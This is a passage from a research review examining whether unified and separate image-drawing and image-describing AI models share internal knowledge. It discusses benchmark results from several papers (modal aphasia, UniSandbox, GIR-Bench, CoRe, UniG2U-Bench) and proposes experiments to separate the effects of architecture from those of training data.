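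Next, the experimenter would average the captioner's activations over patches showing elephants, subtract the average for dogs, and translate the difference into the generator's activation space. She would then have the generator draw a dog and, during the early steps that set the layout, add the translated difference to the activations where the dog was forming. If the models are interchangeable in this respect, an elephant should appear there instead. The reverse test would translate the generator's difference into the captioner's activation space, add it to the captioner's activations for the dog patches in a photograph, and check whether the caption mentions an elephant.

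The generator's own elephant-minus-dog difference would provide a ceiling, and a difference from a second generator would show how much any transfer between models loses. Maps fitted on shuffled photographs and random directions of equal size would provide a floor. The experimenter should also test GloVe vectors and a text-only language model as sources, because a captioner that does no better than these has added no visual information. A failure would be harder to interpret because, as Smith and colleagues point out, it can mean either that no suitable linear map exists or that the experimenter didn't find one.

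The experiment would be even more informative if it tested a property that captions rarely mention, such as which of two cups is nearer. The experimenter could fit the map on scenes without cups, then use it to transfer the difference between the captioner's states for "left cup nearer" and "right cup nearer" to the generator. If the generator redrew the same two cups with the other one in front, word statistics could hardly explain the change, because the vector for "cup" is the same in both cases.

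## Whether a single model that draws and describes agrees with itself

Shared understanding should be most likely in a unified model, which is trained both to describe images and to generate them, because the two abilities share much of their training data and often most of their weights. If even that much sharing doesn't guarantee that a model can describe what it can draw, then a common origin isn't enough to explain why two separate models behave alike. There is already some reason to doubt that it does, since a few unified models lost objects faster over repeated rounds of describing and drawing than a pair of separate models did.

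### The generative AI paradox

The physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand" makes creating a condition of understanding. It leaves open whether something can create without understanding, and West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argue that AI models can. Their hypothesis compares a model with people on a task $t$:

$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\ \Rightarrow\ u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\varepsilon$$

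Here $g$ measures generation, $u$ measures understanding, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin large enough to matter. The formula means that a person who could draw as well as the model would understand pictures clearly better than the model does.

West and colleagues measured understanding by having a model pick the right output from several candidates (selective evaluation) and answer questions about a finished output (interrogative evaluation). For the selective test on images, Midjourney drew four pictures for each prompt, and people judged whether any of them matched it. CLIP, OpenCLIP and people then chose which of two pictures fit the prompt.

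| Source of prompts | Midjourney drew a match | People chose correctly | Best CLIP or OpenCLIP model chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 93% | 88% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 99% | 85% |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 97% | 88% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 100% | 85% |

The drawing and choosing scores aren't comparable, because Midjourney had four attempts and a guess between two pictures is right half the time. The comparison with people is more informative, especially when the choice was hard. When the wrong picture came from the same prompt and had only a subtle mistake, the largest OpenCLIP model chose correctly 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for people.

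In the interrogative test, people correctly answered 96% to 98% of questions about Midjourney's pictures. The largest version of BLIP-2 correctly answered 85% to 91%, and Google's chatbot Bard 56% to 74%.

These figures are out of date, since they come from models as old as Bard. They are also weak evidence about whether a model agrees with itself, because one model drew the pictures and others judged them. In later work, versions of Stable Diffusion often did well at classifying pictures they had generated themselves. West and colleagues also did not test how well people draw, but assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney.

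### Drawing a poster but misdescribing it

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested drawing and describing in one system. In August 2025 they asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, to draw nine famous film posters from memory. In separate conversations, they asked it to describe the same posters without seeing an image or searching the web. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a checklist for each poster and graded the results, and the researchers then corrected its grading by hand.

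The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions about 45%. ChatGPT drew the poster for the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly, with Harry holding a sword. In its description, it replaced the sword with a lit wand and added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy, none of whom appear on the poster.

The 45% partly reflects how Aerni and colleagues built the checklist. Whenever an output contained an invented character or object, they added a requirement that it be absent. All the inventions came from the descriptions, so the descriptions were almost certain to fail these requirements. But the gap remains without them. In the one grading run for which the paper gives full counts, the descriptions failed 43 of the other 122 requirements (35%) and the drawings failed 6 (5%).

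This evidence covers only one system. Aerni and colleagues left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok because neither could reproduce the posters. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's design, so a partly separate network may have made the drawings.

To rule out that explanation, the researchers used two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They made 600 portraits of invented people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories, and gave each person a random name. They then trained the models to draw each person from the name, changing only the weights of the language model at each system's core. Both models learned to draw the right features, but when asked multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as what colour their eyes were, they scored barely above the 20% or so expected from guessing.

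A second experiment replaced the names with made-up words for single shapes, colours, patterns and positions. The models could draw combinations of words that had never occurred together in training, so they had learned what each word contributed to a picture rather than just memorising whole images. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right corner about 97% of the time, yet it did worse than guessing when asked which corner a word stood for.

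These experiments test recall, which is different from describing an image in view. They give no reason to think that Janus-Pro would get the hair colour wrong if it could see the portrait it had just drawn. In a reconstruction test, the captioner always has the picture, so a model with modal aphasia could pass easily. The experiments are evidence against the idea that knowledge stored for drawing is automatically available for writing.

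Aerni and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to visualise each poster before describing it, but this did not close the gap. ChatGPT could not produce a picture in the middle of its answer, so a fairer test would let it draw the poster and then look at the drawing before describing it.

### The same question answered in words and in pictures

In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 646 questions that a model can answer in text or with an image. For example, given a picture of three ducks and two birds, the model has to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and its marks matched people's 92% of the time on a sample of 200.

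Wang and colleagues combine the results into a gap score from 0 to 100. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and a task's difficulty together. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta-\beta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability in one medium, $\beta$ is the difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in a linear probe. The overall gap was 51 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, 72 for BAGEL and 89 for OmniGen2. The score is hard to interpret when a model is weak in both media. Emu3.5 has a gap of 93 on counting, although it answered only 3% of those questions correctly in words and none in pictures.

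The percentages behind the score are more informative. If a model uses the same knowledge to answer in images and in text, it should tend to get the same questions right in both. The last column below is the product of the first two, which is how often both answers would be right if success in one medium were independent of success in the other. The questions are about world knowledge, such as identifying an animal, a landmark or the author of a novel.

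| Model | Right in words | Right in pictures | Right in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| OneCAT | 88.3% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 55.5% |
| Show-o2 | 86.3% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 48.2% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 87.8% | 86.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2% | 35.5% | 29.9% | 30.6% |

For every model, agreement between its drawings and its verbal answers is within two percentage points of chance. BAGEL's Cohen's kappa is about 0.03, though its unequal accuracies would have allowed up to 0.32. Knowing that BAGEL named a landmark correctly therefore hardly helps predict whether it can draw it. These figures are rough because the models got so few of the questions wrong in words. A model may also have identified the right landmark but drawn it badly.

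GPT-Image-1 did show agreement beyond chance on the reasoning questions. It was right in both media 51.0% of the time, compared with 40.9% expected by chance, for a kappa of about 0.43. Some of this agreement probably arises because some questions are harder than others, which makes any two sets of answers agree more often. It also may not be self-agreement, because in the paper's illustrations OpenAI's written answers come from GPT-5-mini and its pictures from GPT-Image-1. If Wang and colleagues used the same pairing to score the benchmark, two separate models agreed with each other more than BAGEL agreed with itself.

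They also tested whether training a model to describe something changes how it draws it, and vice versa. They trained models on about 100 associations, some deliberately altered to be wrong, such as a picture of a banana with the word "apple". Training BAGEL to describe the altered associations brought its score on them to 0.62 in words but left its drawings almost unchanged. Training Show-o to draw them brought its score to 0.89 in pictures, with little change in its descriptions. A little more carried over between describing and drawing when the associations were new facts instead of altered ones.

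This effectively builds a mixed pair, like the swapped captioner and ordinary generator, inside one network, so a round trip would turn a banana into an apple.

### Writing out the reasoning before drawing

A model can fail to draw the answer to a question because it lacks a fact, can't work out the answer, or doesn't pass the answer to the part that draws. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* introduces UniSandbox, a set of artificial tasks meant to tell these failures apart.

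Some UniSandbox tasks require arithmetic, such as drawing 3 − 2 erasers. In others, the model gets arbitrary rules, for instance that A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and must draw the animal that A stands for. Each set of rules comes with two prompts that have different answers, and the model must answer both correctly to score, so it gets no credit for always drawing a cat.

For a third kind of task, the researchers trained the language side of each model on facts about invented people, such as Kaelorix, a blond boy whose favourite fruit is strawberries. They checked in text that the model had learned these facts, then asked it for a picture of Kaelorix's favourite fruit. They also reversed the task by giving the attributes and asking for the person.

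BAGEL can write out its reasoning before it draws, which changes the results a great deal:

| Task | BAGEL draws at once | BAGEL writes its reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, easiest level | 7% | 60% |
| Arithmetic, hardest level | 4% | 23% |
| Arbitrary rules, easiest level | 0% | 75% |
| Arbitrary rules, hardest level | 0% | 46% |
| New facts, from name to attribute or portrait | 10% | 63% |
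| New facts, from attributes to person | 0% | 15% |

The average rose from 3% to 51% across all the reasoning tasks, and from 6% to 44% across the new facts. Janus-Pro, BLIP3-o and Qwen-Image, which the researchers tested only without written reasoning, averaged 5% or less on the reasoning tasks.

BAGEL evidently contains the facts and can often derive the answer. Once it has written "one eraser" or "strawberries", it only has to draw from an ordinary image prompt. The gain from written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of shared internal knowledge than it might appear, because text connects the two abilities, just as it connects a separate captioner and generator.

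*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested open unified models on 300 real animals, plants and places. The models recognised these subjects in photographs 87% to 97% of the time, while their drawings of them scored 0.20 to 0.34. The two results can't be compared directly, because the drawing score is the average similarity between the new image and reference photographs, as measured by the vision encoder DINOv3. Even another real photograph of the same subject would score below 1.

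Comparing two kinds of prompt avoids this problem. One names the subject, such as the Charging Bull statue in New York. The other only hints at it, for example by mentioning the sculptor Arturo Di Modica and the stock market crash of 1987. Every model drew the subject less accurately from the hint, although the models that can read images could recognise most of the subjects in photographs.

Written reasoning had mixed effects on BAGEL's GIR-Bench scores. The score rose from 0.06 to 0.25 on puzzles such as drawing four animals, some ducks and some dogs, with ten legs in total (three ducks and one dog), and from 0.29 to 0.46 on arranging objects by a rule. But it fell from 0.16 to 0.12 on prompts that hinted at a slogan or quotation.

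In one of those cases, BAGEL's reasoning contained the right words, "I Have a Dream", but the picture left them out. When the researchers gave the model only the expanded prompt from that reasoning, the words appeared in the picture. Writing the answer in its reasoning is therefore not always enough for the model to draw it, possibly because the original hint still influences the drawing.

### Shaping one representation for both tasks

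Most of the models in these tests combine parts that developers had trained for one purpose before adding the other. In *CoRe*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to both draw and describe images from the start. The model has 383 million weights and contains no pretrained language model.

CoRe has two encoders, one that turns an image into a sequence of embeddings and one that does the same for a caption. It summarises these embeddings to compare images with captions. It also generates in the same space. To draw a picture, it starts with noise in place of the image embeddings, removes the noise step by step, and converts the result to pixels. It writes captions in the same way. Training combines a contrastive loss, similar to CLIP's, with losses for predicting the pixels and the words.

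Sui and colleagues compared this with training the embeddings for only one of the two purposes, using the same data:

| What shaped the embeddings | Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | Following prompts (GenEval) | Invented objects in captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images with captions, then frozen | 49.5% | 0.400 | 16.5% |
| Generating images and captions | 1.2% | 0.193 | 10.1% |
| Both | 50.6% | 0.461 | 11.2% |

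Training for both drawing and captioning improved both tasks compared with using frozen embeddings, without making recognition worse. This goes against a common view that the two tasks compete because describing needs broad categories while drawing needs fine detail.

Training to generate had a mixed effect on what probes can read from the embeddings. With a linear probe, CoRe's embeddings scored lower at labelling the regions of a scene than embeddings trained only for matching (24.7 versus 30.2). With a more powerful probe, they scored slightly higher (42.4 versus 41.2). They did better on depth with every probe, but only by one to three points. Sui and colleagues conclude that training to generate keeps more information in the embeddings but makes it harder for a linear probe to read. The powerful probe's ability to learn part of the task itself can't easily explain the reversal, because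 both sets of embeddings were tested with the same probe.

CoRe also directly tests whether drawing and describing use the same internal states. The researchers trained a linear probe on real photographs to label regions such as sky or wall, then used it to steer the early steps of drawing towards a sketched layout. The finished pictures matched the sketch on 83% of pixels, compared with 50% without steering. A probe fitted to the model's states when it reads images therefore also works on its states when it draws, without any translation.

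But the matching loss mattered more than sharing one space. When Sui and colleagues gave image generation a second space that the matching loss did not affect, prompt following fell from 0.428 to 0.362. When they gave the second space its own matching loss, prompt following recovered to between 0.411 and 0.423, close to the one-space result. A linear map from the first space could also largely predict a similar second space trained from scratch. The two spaces shared most of their image encoder, so this is much easier than matching two separate models, but it suggests that similar training can produce compatible representations without forcing everything into one space.

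CoRe doesn't contradict the results on modal aphasia, because nobody has taught it to draw a person from a name and then asked it for that person's eye colour.

### Whether drawing helps a model answer questions

If the two abilities support each other, learning to draw pictures should help a model understand them. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UniG2U-Bench* with 3,000 questions on topics including geometry, physics, puzzles, charts, spatial relations and visual illusions. They chose tasks where a sketch should help, such as adding a line to a geometry diagram or tracking the pieces of a sliding puzzle.

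Each unified model had a partner, usually the vision-language model it was built from, that cannot draw. The unified model first answered directly. Then, if it could edit images, it drew an intermediate picture and answered with that picture in view. This separates two effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=A_{\text{direct}}-A_{\text{partner}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{drawing}}=A_{\text{drawing first}}-A_{\text{direct}}$$

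where $A$ is accuracy. For example, if the partner scores 60%, the unified model 56%, and the unified model after drawing 53%, learning to draw has cost 4 points and drawing a sketch another 3.

On most tasks, unified models did worse than their partners, and drawing first made them worse still, often because a mistake in the sketch led to a mistake in the answer. But there were consistent gains on some tasks involving spatial relations, visual illusions and reasoning over several rounds, where a sequence of pictures can record intermediate steps.

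Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between the two training goals. They doubt that the models simply forgot what their partners could do, because developers also kept training them on image understanding. That makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the later data may have been worse or less suited to these questions. Some unified models also had no exact partner, so the researchers used the closest vision-language model they could find. CoRe's comparison is cleaner because it holds the data and encoder design constant, and in that comparison learning to generate did not harm recognition. But CoRe is tiny and was tested on much simpler questions.

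### Architecture, training data or tests

Part of the gap comes from the tests. A picture can fail because of a detail that a written answer wouldn't mention, and a model can compute the correct answer, five erasers, and still draw six. GIR-Bench's two scales exaggerate the gap, and multiple-choice questions favor written answers. These problems can't explain the whole gap, however. UniSandbox tests the same picture with and without written reasoning and limits the number of objects to six, so inability to draw them is a poor explanation of BAGEL's 7%. In the experiments on modal aphasia, the written answers failed rather than the pictures.

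Architecture plausibly contributes too. Li and colleagues note in GIR-Bench that many unified models connect a language model to an image generator through a narrow interface, which may lose what the language model has worked out. UniSandbox offers modest support for this. BLIP3-o, which uses extra trainable inputs called queries to extract information for the generator, did best at drawing newly learned facts without written reasoning. When the researchers decoded the queries for Kaelorix, words for his attributes were most prominent in the middle queries and words for strawberries in the last ones. But BLIP3-o succeeded only 16% of the time, and the four models tested differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the queries.

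Results from Janus-Pro and Harmon count against a purely architectural explanation. The two models generate images by different methods, and in both, the new knowledge about faces went into the shared language model. No narrow interface separated that knowledge from the written answers, but the answers still didn't reflect it.

A simpler explanation is the training data. Aerni and colleagues trained the models to produce a picture from a name, but never a written description. They compare this to the "reversal curse", in which language models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". The web has a similar imbalance, since a page about a film is more likely to show the poster than to describe it in detail.

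Further training can also narrow the gap without changing the architecture. UniSandbox had BAGEL write out its reasoning and draw the answer, kept the pictures that BAGEL itself judged correct, and trained it to draw them directly from the questions, without the reasoning. On the easiest arithmetic, its success without written reasoning rose from 7% to 29%, and training on the easiest level helped with the harder ones too. For the arbitrary rules, training had to start with easy examples and move on to harder ones. Success then rose from 0% to between 27% and 64%, depending on the level. When trained on the hardest rules from the start, the model tended to draw the same object whatever the question.

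Training therefore looks like the largest factor, although even after these gains BAGEL did much worse on arithmetic than it could with written reasoning. A more decisive experiment would teach a model to draw 600 faces and also give it written descriptions of half of them. If the model could then describe the other half, it would have learned to transfer knowledge from pictures to words in general. If it could describe only the faces that came with descriptions, it would need to be taught each fact in both media, even if it used the same weights for both.

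The second outcome would make common training data a better explanation than common design for what separate models share. Captioned pictures of cats can teach a captioner to write "cat" and a generator to draw a cat without either model needing to transfer knowledge between text and images.
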